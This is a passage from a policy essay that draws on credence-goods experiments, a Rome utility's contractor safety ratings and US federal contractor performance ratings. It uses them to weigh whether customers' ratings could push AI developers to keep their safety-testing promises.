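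A public safety track record would remove some of these limits, since every customer could see a broken promise and switch to another supplier. The version of the experiment closest to this combined verifiability, competition and reputation. Undertreatment in that version was 36%, against 60% with verifiability alone, and efficiency was 46%, against 16%. Both differences are significant. But verifiability and competition without reputation already gave an efficiency of 34%, and the rise from 34% to 46% was not significant. Even the best version without liability was little more than half as efficient as liability alone.

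None of these versions let buyers see how a seller had treated others. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a later experiment by Wanda Mimra and colleagues in which buyers could see this, but these public histories did not necessarily reduce cheating. Sellers cheated more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Buyers were more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them, and low prices left sellers with less profit to protect. Klein and Leffler's warning about thin profit margins also applies to public records.

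### Garages, repair shops and taxis

Students playing for a few euros may not behave like businesses with a reputation to protect. The field evidence is more favourable to reputation, but much of the improvement is in things customers can easily see.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which the economist Henry Schneider sent undercover customers to garages. Some said they were new in town and looking for a reliable garage, while others said they were about to leave. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of repeat business did not make the garages more honest, but it reduced the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The garages seem to have competed for loyal customers on this fee, which customers could compare. Rasch and Waibel, using undercover tests by Germany's automobile association, found that garages with less reason to care about their reputation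 had a stronger incentive to overcharge.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether online reviews identify honest computer repairers. They took laptops with a loose memory module, which a technician can simply push back into place, to 58 shops in Berlin. Every shop fixed the fault. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43.48 on average, and those with below-median ratings charged €59.52.

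Customers can't easily tell whether a repair bill is fair, and the reviewers' star ratings depended heavily on whether staff were friendly and whether the repair worked. The ratings still helped predict overcharging and unnecessary work. This somewhat supports the idea that customers can learn about a company's hidden conduct from conduct they can see, such as the accuracy of its release forecasts. But all of these shops fixed the fault, so the result can't show whether ratings identify sellers who do too little.

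Yelp's reviews were useful only when the site's software judged them reliable. Yelp recommends those reviews, which made up 23% of its reviews of these shops. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, while shops with more positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend charged more. Fake praise is a plausible explanation. A safety record that a developer could fill with flattering entries might be worse than no record.

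Reputation worked most clearly in an experiment with taxis in Athens. Alysandratos, Georganas and Sutter (2024), in *Disentangling Reputation from Selection Effects in Markets with Informational Asymmetries*, sent four assistants on the same routes at the same times, for 476 rides. The first took an ordinary taxi. The second hailed a taxi on the street, choosing one whose driver also worked through an app called Beat. The third booked a Beat driver through the app, and the fourth took an Uber. Only passengers who booked through an app could rate the driver, and both apps removed drivers whose average rating fell below 4.5 out of 5.

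| Type of ride | Assistants' rating (out of 5) | Score for bad conduct | Average fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi | 3.16 | 0.91 | €11.09 |
| Beat driver, stopped in the street | 3.25 | 0.77 | €11.00 |
| Beat driver, booked in the app | 3.65 | 0.48 | €10.72 |
| Uber | 3.94 | 0.23 | €9.92 |

Bad conduct included smoking, texting and driving through red lights. Beat drivers behaved no better than ordinary taxi drivers when passengers could not rate them, which suggests that the ratings changed their behavior and that the app did not simply attract better drivers. Uber drivers behaved best, perhaps because they could not turn to ordinary taxi work if they lost their place on the app, though Uber also chose its drivers and set their fares.

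These ratings directly affected whether a driver could keep getting customers, and they covered things that a passenger notices during the ride. Fares depend partly on detours, which a stranger to the city would miss. They were only slightly lower for Beat drivers booked in the app than for those hailed on the street, and the difference was only weakly significant. An AI developer with a similar incentive might put more effort into reliability and customer support than into tests its customers never see.

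### From treatments to safety tests

In the AI market, the developer is the seller, and the buyer's problem corresponds to how dangerous a new, untested model is. A short round of tests is enough for a harmless model but is undertreatment for a dangerous one. Overtreatment would mean running tests that the model does not need, which a developer in a race has little reason to do. A developer that always runs only a short round can look careful for as long as its models happen to be harmless.

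Customers also get worse feedback than the students did. An undertreated buyer saw the loss at the end of the round, but a company that uses a badly tested model may never learn that the testing was poor. A published list of completed tests resembles the experiment's verifiability condition, which did little by itself.

Liability is harder to apply to AI. The software enforced it perfectly and in advance, so the closest equivalent in AI is a binding requirement to test a model adequately before release, rather than the right to sue afterwards. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that liability works under a wider range of conditions than verifiability, but warn that it may work less well in practice. A good treatment can fail by chance, and a court may be unable to establish whether the seller did enough. For AI, a regulator would first have to decide how much testing is sufficient.

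The sellers in the 2011 experiment always knew what the buyer needed, but AI developers often don't. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 576 participants that compared sellers whose diagnosis was always right with sellers whose diagnosis was right 70% of the time. The less accurate diagnosis made sellers less likely to follow the most efficient course and buyers less willing to trade. Even an honest developer that has kept every promise could therefore test too little.

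### Where AI customers differ from the students

Large business customers have advantages that the students lacked. A bank or a cloud company can hire specialists, demand test results before signing and write testing requirements into a contract. Its business may also be large enough that losing it would hurt the developer. Neither side knows which deal will be the last, so the prediction that reputation must fail does not apply. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how well reputation could work between a developer and its largest customers.

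A little expertise can leave customers worse off, though. In an earlier part of their study, Kerschbamer and colleagues had customers tell the repair shop what they thought was wrong with the laptop, or set a price limit based on that guess. A correct guess did not lower the bill. When the guess or the price limit pointed to a more serious fault, 22% of shops claimed unnecessary work, compared with 7% of the other shops. A customer that asks for the wrong safety tests might likewise get and pay for them without being any safer.

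AI developers can also bring in outside evaluators, who are a little like a doctor who diagnoses a patient but doesn't sell the treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues that separated diagnosis from treatment. Overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%, and the gain in efficiency was small and not significant. An evaluator with nothing to sell has less reason to exaggerate a problem, but may also have little reason to look hard for one. One theoretical answer, from Bester and Dahm, is to pay the diagnostician less if the cheap treatment fails. That would be difficult with AI models whose failures take years to appear or harm people who never learn the cause.

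The largest difference is who suffers when the treatment fails. Suppose, in the round with prices of 6 and 8, that an undertreated major problem harmed a stranger instead of the buyer. The buyer would get the full 10 points of value from either treatment. Under verifiability, the buyer would keep 4 points after paying 6 for the cheap treatment, but only 2 after paying 8 for the expensive one. The buyer would therefore prefer undertreatment, and better information about sellers would help the buyer find one who undertreats.

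Something similar happens with vehicle emissions tests in California, where a car that wrongly passes pollutes everyone's air. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and that stations' failure rates also affected demand. Reputation therefore gave stations a reason to be lenient. AI customers who bear little of the harm from a catastrophe might similarly prefer a developer known for quick releases. A binding testing requirement would not depend on their preferences, provided that someone other than the customer enforced it.

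## An Italian utility that rated its contractors

Unlike the students in the laboratory, ACEA had engineers who could inspect a seller's work. ACEA is a publicly owned company that supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. In 2007, after fatal accidents on its electricity works, it began to rate the contractors who maintained its power grid, and it later used the ratings to decide who won contracts.

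Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini studied the results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016), and Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues extended the work in a 2023 version with the same title. The economists had helped to design the system and present it to contractors, so they were not entirely detached observers.

### From audits to awards

Before 2007, ACEA generally gave each contract to the lowest bidder. Its contracts included penalties for bad work, but it rarely if ever enforced them, because Italian courts were slow and managers wanted to stay on good terms with contractors. It introduced the new system in stages.

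| Date | What changed | Basis for awarding contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2007 | New audits began. ACEA told contractors it was only modernizing its paper records. | Price |
| 20 December 2007 | ACEA announced that audit results would count in future awards. | Price |
| 18 May 2010 | Scored auctions began. | 75% price, 25% rating |
| June 2011 | Scored auctions ended after 36 contracts. Audits continued, and inspectors gained the power to stop work over serious violations. | Price |

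ACEA held four more meetings in the 13 months after the announcement. It told each contractor its own rating privately and showed everyone the distribution of ratings.

The auditors had a list of 136 pass-or-fail items, 51 on safety and 85 on the quality of the work. Each item had a weight from 2 to 10. Using protective equipment and fencing off the site had weights of 10, a fire extinguisher had 9, and the paintwork on an electrical cabinet had 2. Most items applied only to certain jobs, so a typical audit covered 34.

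A contractor's rating was the weighted share of items it had passed over the previous 12 months. If an audit covered only protective equipment, the fire extinguisher and the paintwork, a contractor that failed only on paintwork would score 19 out of 21, or 90%, while one that failed only on protective equipment would score 11 out of 21, or 52%.

Each week ACEA randomly sorted its 12 auditors into teams of three and randomly chose the sites to visit. This made it harder for a contractor to prepare for a visit or bribe an auditor. The auditors' pay and promotion did not depend on the scores they gave.

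### What a bad rating cost

ACEA set a maximum price for each job, and firms bid by offering a percentage discount. In the scored auctions, the contract went to the firm with the highest value of

Score = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × rating

with both measured from 0 to 100. One point of rating was therefore worth a third of a point of discount. Suppose the maximum price is €500,000 and a firm rated 90 offers a 20% discount, which is a bid of €400,000. A rival has to bid below the amount in the last column to beat it.

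| Rival's rating | Discount that ties | Bid that ties |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20.0% | €400,000 |
| 76 | 24.7% | €376,700 |
| 50 | 33.3% | €333,300 |
| 25 | 41.7% | €291,700 |

The average rating before the announcement was about 25, and a firm that stayed there would have needed an enormous discount. By the time of the scored auctions, every bidder that Andreyanov and colleagues analyzed had a rating above 76. Winners averaged a rating of 90 and a discount of 27%, compared with 88 and 19% for all bidders. The winners' two-point lead in rating was worth less than one percentage point of discount, so price still seems to have decided most of the awards.

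### Better work at about the same price

Contractors passed about 25% of the audited items before the announcement and more than 80% by the first scored auction. The pass rate later settled at about 90%. An earlier version of the study, *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Pacini and Spagnolo, 2016), gave the rise as 25% to 80%. On items such as fences and warning signs, the pass rate rose from 10% to 61% before any rating had affected an award, and eventually to 94%.

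Most of the improvement therefore came from the contractors' expectation that ratings would count. They had no guarantee that ACEA would go through with its plan, and they waited almost two and a half years for the first scored auction. An AI customer that announced a similar plan might also see results before it awarded any contracts, if developers believed it.

Decarolis and colleagues say the gains lasted at least ten years, based on audits up to April 2017. But ACEA stopped using ratings in awards in 2011, and for the next six years its inspectors could halt a job until the contractor fixed a problem. ACEA's managers also thought most of the gains came from better management at the contractors, which might have lasted anyway. The later results therefore can't show that a rating by itself keeps working for a decade.

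ACEA did not pay significantly more for the better work. Its average discount rose by about 3.5 percentage points after the announcement relative to similar contracts at other Italian buyers, but this change was not statistically significant. Discounts seem to have risen by about 6 points at first and then fallen back, though some of the statistical checks make this pattern less certain. Only a firm with a contract could earn a rating, so firms had a reason to bid low while they were building up their ratings. Once nearly every firm had a good rating, another good audit gave it little advantage.

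The contractors probably bore much of the cost. Andreyanov and colleagues used the bids from the scored auctions to estimate what would have happened if only price had counted. ACEA would have received almost the same discount, but the average winner's profit would have been about €9,400 instead of €8,200, before counting what firms had spent to improve their ratings. Careful firms had to compete with each other, so a good record helped a firm win work but didn't make the work more profitable. This differs from Klein and Leffler's theory, in which buyers pay extra to keep a seller honest. If every AI developer earned a good safety rating, the rating might likewise become a cost of staying in the market rather than a source of extra profit.

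The benefits to the public are less certain than the audit scores. ACEA's customers had about 43 fewer minutes of long blackouts a year relative to customers of other large electricity distributors, which the economists value at €6.6 million. Even under their most pessimistic assumption about prices, the system cost ACEA only €2.2 million a year.

They also put the value of preventing fatal accidents at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, but this estimate looks too high. It assumes one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small safety violations, and counts each accident prevented as saving all four workers on a typical site. That implies two or three lives saved every year, but a search of local newspapers found only four deaths on ACEA's jobs in 15 years.

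### Was it the rating?

The timing helps to rule out the possibility that contractors improved simply because inspectors were watching them. Audits began two months before the announcement, but compliance was still between 20% and 30% during those months and jumped afterwards. A statistical test for sudden changes at any date found one in the month of the announcement. On their first audit after the announcement, the 26 firms that ACEA had not audited before did no worse than the seven that it had, though these are small groups.

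The contractors also improved most where it helped their ratings. Before the announcement, each extra point of an item's weight made a contractor about 2.6 percentage points less likely to pass it. Afterwards, each extra point made a contractor 1.1 percentage points more likely to pass. Contractors were quicker to fix simple problems, such as missing helmets and signs, which suggests that the auditors had not just become more generous.

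Delays and cost overruns did not get worse, even though they did not affect the rating, and the blackout figures came from the national regulator. Both facts suggest that contractors did not just learn what inspectors checked and neglect everything else. ACEA did not rate contractors in its water business, and leaks there did not decrease relative to those at other companies.

Most of the improvement took place within firms that kept working for ACEA, rather than because the worst firms left. Of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, but they dropped out gradually and their bids had been similar to those of the firms that stayed.

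Together, these checks are good evidence that the planned use of ratings caused most of the early improvement. The main weakness is that nobody audited contractors at another utility for comparison. The 25% starting figure also comes from only about two months of audits, and another change at ACEA in late 2007 could have contributed to the improvement.

The method might not work for buyers in a weaker position than ACEA, which was the largest buyer in its market. It awarded about 43 similar contracts a year, so a contractor with a bad rating stood to lose a lot of work. Andreyanov and colleagues say the method is suitable only where a buyer holds many auctions for similar contracts. Few customers buy AI this way, and a frontier developer could lose almost any one of them without much damage.

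ACEA also wanted to reduce harm that fell mainly on other people, since fences and protective equipment protect passers-by and workers, and the workers were mostly the contractors' employees. ACEA's managers cared partly because of the deaths and partly because the company was publicly owned. The case therefore shows that a buyer can choose to reward this kind of safety, but not how many private companies would.

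Even ACEA did not keep the system for long. The contractors strongly opposed it, its legality was doubtful, and a new management team abandoned it.

### Whether ratings shut out newcomers

The legal doubts came from a worry about competition. According to FREE Policy Briefs (2014), European Union regulators believed that using suppliers' reputations to award public contracts would lead to manipulation in favor of local firms, so EU rules limited the practice. A 2014 directive relaxed those rules by letting public buyers use past performance to restrict who may bid, according to Bocconi University. Some US senators have had a similar worry about how federal ratings would affect small businesses.

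ACEA tried to avoid the problem by giving newcomers the average rating of the other bidders in the auction. The same rule covered any firm with fewer than seven audits in the past 12 months. Newcomers still had to pass basic checks of their finances, capacity and experience. But a firm with a bad rating could gain by starting again under a new name. If the other bidders averaged 88, a firm rated 76 would gain 12 points, worth 4 points of discount.

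Only three new firms bid after the announcement, but this is weak evidence of the rule's effect because ratings did not affect awards for most of that time. A few firms won a larger share of the work once scored auctions began, but ACEA also cut the number of contracts from 56 in 2010 to 34 in 2011, which could explain the change.

Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) tested the worry in a laboratory in *Past performance and entry in procurement*. Participants played in groups of three, and each game had three auctions. Two established firms competed in the first two auctions, and a third firm with lower costs could join the last. The lowest bidder won and then chose whether to deliver high quality, which cost an established firm €2.00, or low quality, which cost it €1.50. The newcomer could produce low quality for about €0.13.

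In one version, past quality did not affect later auctions. In the other three, an established firm that had just delivered high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. These three versions differed only in the newcomer's unearned bonus.

Whether the newcomer should enter depends on the size of this bonus. A well-rated established firm can bid as little as €0.75 and still cover its costs, because the buyer pays it double its bid, or €1.50. To win, the newcomer has to bid about the same. With no bonus, it earns about €0.63 from the auction, less than the €1 it would get for staying out. If it also receives double its bid, it earns about €1.38 and should enter. With the middle bonus, which pays one and a half times its bid, it earns about €1, almost the same as staying out.

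The results partly support the regulators' worry. When newcomers started with the lowest score, the system raised quality but reduced entry. When they started with a positive score, both quality and entry could be significantly higher than with no system. The buyer paid only moderately more, and sometimes no more, even after counting the bonuses.

Butler and colleagues did not expect such a good result and could not explain it with this experiment. One possibility they raise is that unequal ratings make it harder for firms to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The game was also very simple, and its buyer always knew the quality of the work.

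A generous starting score gives credit to AI developers whose precautions nobody has checked, a drawback for customers that the experiment leaves out. ACEA's combination of an average score and basic entry checks seems a reasonable compromise, but for AI the checks would have to cover safety as well as finances.

### An AI tender

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to buy an AI system for up to $10 million. Two developers each bid $8 million. Swift can deliver now and has a safety rating of 60. Steady has a rating of 90 but needs three more months to finish testing. The hospitals value each month's delay at $400,000, so they treat Steady's bid as $9.2 million. Measured from the $10 million maximum, Swift offers a 20% discount and Steady offers 8%.

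With ACEA's weights, Swift scores 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. Steady scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 90 = 28.5, so Swift wins. If the rating counts for 30% instead of 25%, Steady wins by 32.6 to 32. The choice flips when the weight on the rating is

D/(D + R)

where D is Swift's lead in adjusted discount and R is Steady's lead in rating. Here it is 12/(12 + 30), or about 29%. The next table gives the weight that Steady needs for other delays and ratings.

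| Steady's delay | Steady's rating is 30 points higher | Steady's rating is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 29% |
| 3 months | 29% | 55% |
| 6 months | 44% | 71% |

At ACEA's weight of 25%, a 30-point lead makes up for two and a half months of delay, while a 10-point lead makes up for only about 25 days. The smaller lead may be more realistic if developers respond as the contractors did and all end up with high ratings. A developer with a 30-point lead could also use it to charge $1 million more than an equally fast rival, which would be a reputation premium created by the award rule.

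One tender like this would hardly affect a developer's plans. In the earlier example, a developer gains $2 billion by skipping its tests, and customers have to cut its profit by hundreds of millions of dollars every quarter to deter it. If each contract brought $3 million in profit, $200 million a quarter would mean about 67 lost contracts. Many customers, or a few very large ones, would have to use similar ratings.

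### What auditors could check

ACEA's items worked as a rating because an engineer could answer each one yes or no. Some AI safety practices could fit the same format.

| Practice | What an auditor could check | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Testers had access for as many days as the developer promised | The public |
| Testing the right model | The version on sale is the one that the testers examined | Customers and the public |
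| Protection against theft | Everyone who opened the model's files last week had permission | Customers and the public |
| Incident reports | The developer told customers about each serious failure by its own deadline | Customers |
| Emergency shutdown | Staff practiced withdrawing a model within the past year | Customers and the public |

Like any track record, these checks would cover what a developer did, not how good its tests were. The weights would also matter a lot, because ACEA's contractors paid most attention to the items that counted most. If the weights were wrong, a developer could earn a high score from good paperwork. Engineers know from long experience which hazards kill people on building sites, but nobody has comparable evidence about which precautions prevent AI catastrophes.

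Auditors would also need enough occasions to inspect. ACEA carried out more than 900 audits a year and ignored a firm's individual rating until the firm had been audited seven times in 12 months. A developer that releases three major models a year would never reach seven audits if auditors looked only at releases. They could also inspect security and incident reports every month, at unpredictable times, but the developer would have to give them access.

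## The US government's contractor performance ratings

The US government buys on a far larger scale than ACEA. In fiscal year 2007 it committed more than $456 billion to over 160,000 contractors, according to *Federal Contractors* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Federal agencies have had to write evaluations of their contractors since 1993. They now keep these evaluations in a shared database, the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS), so a supplier that performs poorly for one agency could in theory lose business with all of them.

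In ACEA's formula, the rating always counted for a quarter of the score. Each US federal agency decides how much contractor performance ratings count, and many officials give them little attention.

### One rating, from contract to award

US agencies generally have to evaluate any contract worth more than $250,000, according to HigherGov's *CPARS Benchmarking and Trends* (2023). A $3 million Navy contract for a year of software support, for example, would be above that threshold. HigherGov, which sells data on government contracts, puts the total at about 120,000 evaluations a year.

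At the end of the year, the Navy's contracting officer writes the evaluation or delegates it, often to the manager of the software project. Whoever writes it should consult technical staff and the software's users. The main factors are quality, schedule, cost control, management and the use of small businesses as subcontractors, but the writer can add other matters, such as unpaid taxes. Each factor gets one of five grades: Exceptional, Very Good, Satisfactory, Marginal or Unsatisfactory.

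In this example, the software works well but arrives two months late, so the company gets Very Good for quality and Marginal for schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors* explains how the company can contest its ratings. It has 14 days to comment or object. Someone above the contracting officer reviews any disagreement, but the agency has the final say. Courts have agreed to hear challenges to evaluations, although in 2009 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that it had no power to make the Air Force withdraw one.

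A year later, the Army wants similar software and the company bids. Army officials normally have to consider each bidder's past performance, so they read the Navy's evaluation and the company's reply, and perhaps call the Navy. They then weigh what they learn against price and technical quality. Only the government and the company can see the evaluation, so it would not help a bank considering the same supplier. A public safety track record would be open to every customer.

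A bad record can lose a contractor a large contract, but this seems to be unusual. GAO describes an Air Force contractor that lost a follow-on contract worth over $1 billion, mainly because it had performed poorly on the previous one. The contractor then changed its management and procedures. Past performance was a factor in all 62 of the contract competitions that GAO examined, and in 38% it ranked first, or tied for first, among the factors other than cost. Yet over 60% of the contracting officers GAO interviewed said it rarely or never decided who won. Many preferred to rely on price or the technical proposal, which they considered more objective. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so these percentages may not hold for the whole government.

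### Missing, late and thin reports

Officials had good reason to distrust the ratings, as several audits found.

| Period | What the figures cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2007 | About 22,900 contracts that needed an evaluation, at the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and NASA | 31% had one |
| Published in 2008 | Defense contracts worth more than $5 million | 68% had overdue reports, and 82% lacked enough detail to justify the grades |
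| May 2013 to May 2016 | 238 reports from 18 defense offices | 35% were late, by 73 days on average, and 84% broke the rules on content |
| End of fiscal year 2022 | The whole government | 49,638 evaluations were overdue |

The first row comes from GAO, which also cites the 2008 figures from the Defense Department's inspector general. The third row comes from the inspector general's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017), and the last from HigherGov.

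The inspector general's auditors found that by 2017 defense officials were generally writing the reports they owed, which suggests an improvement since 2007. The reports were still poor, because officials often failed to explain their grades or skipped required factors. The auditors did not pick the 238 reports at random, so the 84% is not an estimate for the whole department. The 2022 backlog also looks worse than it was, because it includes many old evaluations that nobody finished.

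The Army awarded a $280 million munitions contract to a company that had already lost several contracts for failing to deliver. The contracting officer told GAO that this history would have affected the decision, but agencies were not required to record such terminations in the shared database. The company then defaulted on the Army contract too.

### Why almost nobody gets a low grade

Reports disagree on whether grades are rising or falling, mostly because they cover different years. Federal News Network published figures from the company GovConRx showing that Satisfactory grades became more common from 2014 to 2018 and the two higher grades became less common. HigherGov found that the higher grades had been declining for over a decade, but that the decline slowed or reversed for many factors in fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

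HigherGov suggests that grades recovered because agencies had moved away from choosing the cheapest acceptable bid. The timing fits that explanation, but many of these contracts run for three to five years, so most of the work that officials graded in 2021 and 2022 probably began under the old rules.

Fewer than 2% of contractors a year have received the low grades of Marginal or Unsatisfactory since 2015, according to HigherGov. Officials' accounts suggest that good performance does not fully explain this. For *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information*, Hawkins (2014) interviewed eight people who evaluated contractors for one military service. All seven who discussed accuracy said that evaluations were too often wrong, and several described grades as inflated. Hawkins concludes that buyers rarely use the ratings to distinguish between bidders.

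A passing grade may do little to reduce a buyer's risk of hiring a bad contractor. Suppose 10% of contractors do poor work, and officials give a low grade to one in six of them and to nobody else. Then 1.7% of contractors get a low grade, in line with HigherGov's figure. Of the contractors that pass, 8.5% still do poor work, so choosing one of them reduces the buyer's risk only from 10% to 8.5%.

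Officials have several reasons to be lenient. GAO heard that they sometimes "water down" an assessment if they expect the contractor to contest it, or if few other companies can do the work. Officials can also find it hard to tell whether a delay was the contractor's fault or came from the government changing its mind. Some of Hawkins's interviewees thought it unfair to give a company a low grade for one failure among many successes, especially when the grade could keep it from winning future contracts.

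Evaluations also take time. Hawkins puts the average at nearly two weeks of one person's work. A former procurement official told Federal News Network that a contracting officer needs between a few minutes and a few hours, though that estimate may cover only the writing. Satisfactory, the middle grade, takes the least time to justify, so busy officials have a reason to give it to everyone. One new program manager told Hawkins that they had asked the contractor what it wanted in its evaluation and then written that.

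An official who writes an honest evaluation does work that mostly benefits other buyers. GAO found that 65% of NASA's contractors and 47% of the Department of Homeland Security's also worked for the Defense Department. Suppose a Marginal grade would take an office 60 hours of argument and save future buyers 400 hours of trouble. If that office will award only one in twenty of the future contracts, it can expect to save only 20 hours itself, so a Satisfactory is easier to give. AI customers would have the same problem if they had to report developers' failures themselves. A bank that documented a broken safety promise would risk a quarrel with its supplier, while its competitors would benefit from the warning without taking that risk.

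Some officials instead use ratings to threaten or punish contractors. Hawkins found this particularly where the government depended on a single supplier and had little other leverage. AI buyers could be tempted to do the same, because they have few frontier developers to choose from. (The government also has harsher tools than a low rating, such as the supply-chain designation that the Pentagon applied to Anthropic.) If buyers used ratings this way, a developer with a low rating could plausibly blame a quarrel with the customer, and other buyers would struggle to tell whether that was true.

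Even so, four of the six people who discussed contractors' motivation with Hawkins thought the evaluations encouraged better work. Only two of the six who discussed awards thought the evaluations had any influence on who won. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits what happened at ACEA, where contractors improved before any rating had affected an award.

### Why a percentage is not enough

In 2009 GAO said that agencies' rating systems were too different to combine. NASA rated contractors on four factors, while the Defense Department used 16. The government standardized the factors and grades in 2013, which made it easier to summarize a company's record as a set of percentages. The Air Force then relied too heavily on those summaries.

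A federal agency wanted instructors for a base in Texas and received 16 bids. To compare past performance, it looked only at charts from the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS) showing what percentage of a company's ratings fell at each grade. It decided that JMark Services, which had the third-lowest price, and the cheapest bidder had roughly equal records, and it chose the cheapest. JMark protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal contracts, arguing that it had done exactly this kind of work before and the winner had not.

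GAO upheld the protest in July 2019. SmallGovCon's *GAO to Agency* recounts that the charts counted some items nobody had rated and left out two factors, including one on which JMark had many Exceptional grades. The Air Force had also asked bidders for examples of similar work and then ignored whether the work was similar. Under the decision, agencies may still use percentages, but they can't base their whole judgment on figures that are incomplete or have little to do with the job.

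A score for AI safety promises could mislead buyers in the same way. Suppose one developer has kept 49 of its 50 promises and another has kept 47. The first scores higher, at 98% to 94%. But if the first failed to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and the second sent three customer notices a day late, most people would consider the second safer. Buyers would need to see the individual entries to know this.

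### A plan to record only failures

In 2025 both chambers of Congress tried to fix inflated grades by abolishing grades for defense contracts. Drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, would have stopped officials from recording good or average performance. Representative Elise Stefanik, who proposed the House version, wanted officials to record only measurable failures. Executive Gov reports that a failure would have counted only if it materially affected the contract or the government's interests.

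According to SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, the events in the Senate draft included defective products, late deliveries, false claims, serious cybersecurity failures and breaches of safety rules. Software would have calculated each contractor's score from the events officials entered, adjusted for the number and dollar value of its contracts. The Defense Department would have had to design the formula.

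Reformers wanted an "objective, fact-based, and simplified system", according to HSToday's *House, Senate Seek to Overhaul How DOD Evaluates Contractors*. Officials can more easily prove that a delivery was 40 days late than defend the difference between ratings of Satisfactory and Very Good. Under that system, they also would not have had to write a report when nothing had gone wrong.

Contractors had long worried that more emphasis on past performance could amount to unofficial blacklisting. Reformers could answer that the new records would contain only verifiable facts, and the drafts seem to have kept contractors' right to reply. But contractors would have lost credit for excellent work, which can help them win against a slightly cheaper rival. SmallGovCon also expected trouble for companies that work for both the Defense Department and civilian agencies, which would keep different kinds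 of records.

Another objection is that adjusting for size can penalize small companies. Hayes (2026) points out in *What's Changed in Past Performance Evaluation* that one failure would give a company with a single contract a failure rate of 100%, while a company with 50 contracts would have a rate of 2%. Without the adjustment, though, the larger company would tend to look worse just because it did more work. Counting dollars as well as contracts would not help a small company much, because its contracts tend to be small too. It would be fairer to require a minimum number of contracts before a score counts, similar to ACEA's rule of seven audits.

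The House passed its bill in September 2025 and the Senate passed its own in October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. SmallGovCon expected the change to survive because the two versions were so similar. But the law firm PilieroMazza reports that the final act, which President Trump signed on 18 December, left the change out. The reason is unclear, though a basic disagreement between the chambers seems unlikely, since both had backed the idea.

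The plan had not visibly returned by the following summer. When committees reported new defense bills on 15 June 2026, neither the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) nor the U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) had a section heading about contractor ratings.

### Rare failures and few suppliers

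A record of failures works best when failures are common enough to show a pattern. AI catastrophes are too rare for this, but broken promises about testing might be common enough. The next table compares a careless developer with a careful one. The first row uses the earlier example, in which the careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and the careful one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In the second row, each developer makes 12 testing promises a year, and the careless one breaks 10% of them and the careful one 2%.

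| What the record counts | Chance that the careless developer's record is clean | Chance that the careful developer's record is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes over five years | 95% | 99.5% |
| Broken testing promises over two years | 8% | 62% |

A clean record on testing promises is nearly eight times as likely to belong to the careful developer as to the less careful one. A rating system that records only failures could therefore be useful for AI if it counted broken promises as well as disasters. A government buyer would probably have to write the promises into the contract, so that breaking one was a reportable failure.

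The calculation assumes that someone always notices and reports a broken promise, which is hard to believe given the audits. If officials reported failures only as often as they completed evaluations in 2007, 69% of failures would go unrecorded. Under the current system, a buyer can at least see that an evaluation is missing, but in a system that records only failures, a company that nobody has checked looks the same as one that has done everything right. ACEA's inspectors recorded passes as well as failures, so a high rating showed that a company had been checked.

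Adjusting for contract volume also works poorly for severe failures. If thieves steal a dangerous model from a developer with 50 contracts, the success of the other 49 doesn't reduce the danger to the public. If the developer then doubles its contracts, its failure rate halves even if its security hasn't improved. This would be perverse in a race, because the developer that grew fastest could lower its failure rate most quickly.

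Failures are also harder to count for AI, because one model may serve all of a developer's customers. If a flaw affects all 50 agencies that use the model, officials could record one failure or 50, giving the developer a failure rate of 2% or 100%. Adjusting for how much a developer sells makes sense for late deliveries and similar faults, but severe failures should be reported separately and in full.

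A developer's record is harder to act on when there are few suppliers. An agency that depends on one model may keep buying it even if the developer's record is bad, though it could still respond with a shorter contract, a smaller fee or more inspections. Negative-only reporting would give officials less room to be lenient, but they would still have to decide whether a failure was material, and developers would fight hardest over those decisions.

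For AI, then, a negative-only record looks worse than a complete list of promises and outcomes. The main advantage of a negative-only record is that it replaces vague grades with facts people can check, and a complete list can do the same.

### What did change in 2026

A wider overhaul of federal purchasing rules took effect while the negative-only plan was stalled. According to Hayes, the rules used to describe evaluations as information for choosing future contractors, but since 1 April 2026 they have directed agencies to use past performance throughout the buying process. An agency could consider past performance when deciding whether to extend a contract for another year or how large a bonus to pay. Hayes works for a company that advises government contractors and wrongly says that the negative-only plan became law, so this account deserves some caution.

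If it is right, the change could make a record matter more to a company in a hurry, because the penalty would come sooner. For the developer in the earlier example, which values a dollar next quarter at 80 cents today, losing $200 million next quarter is as bad as losing $160 million today, while losing it a year from now is only as bad as losing $82 million today.

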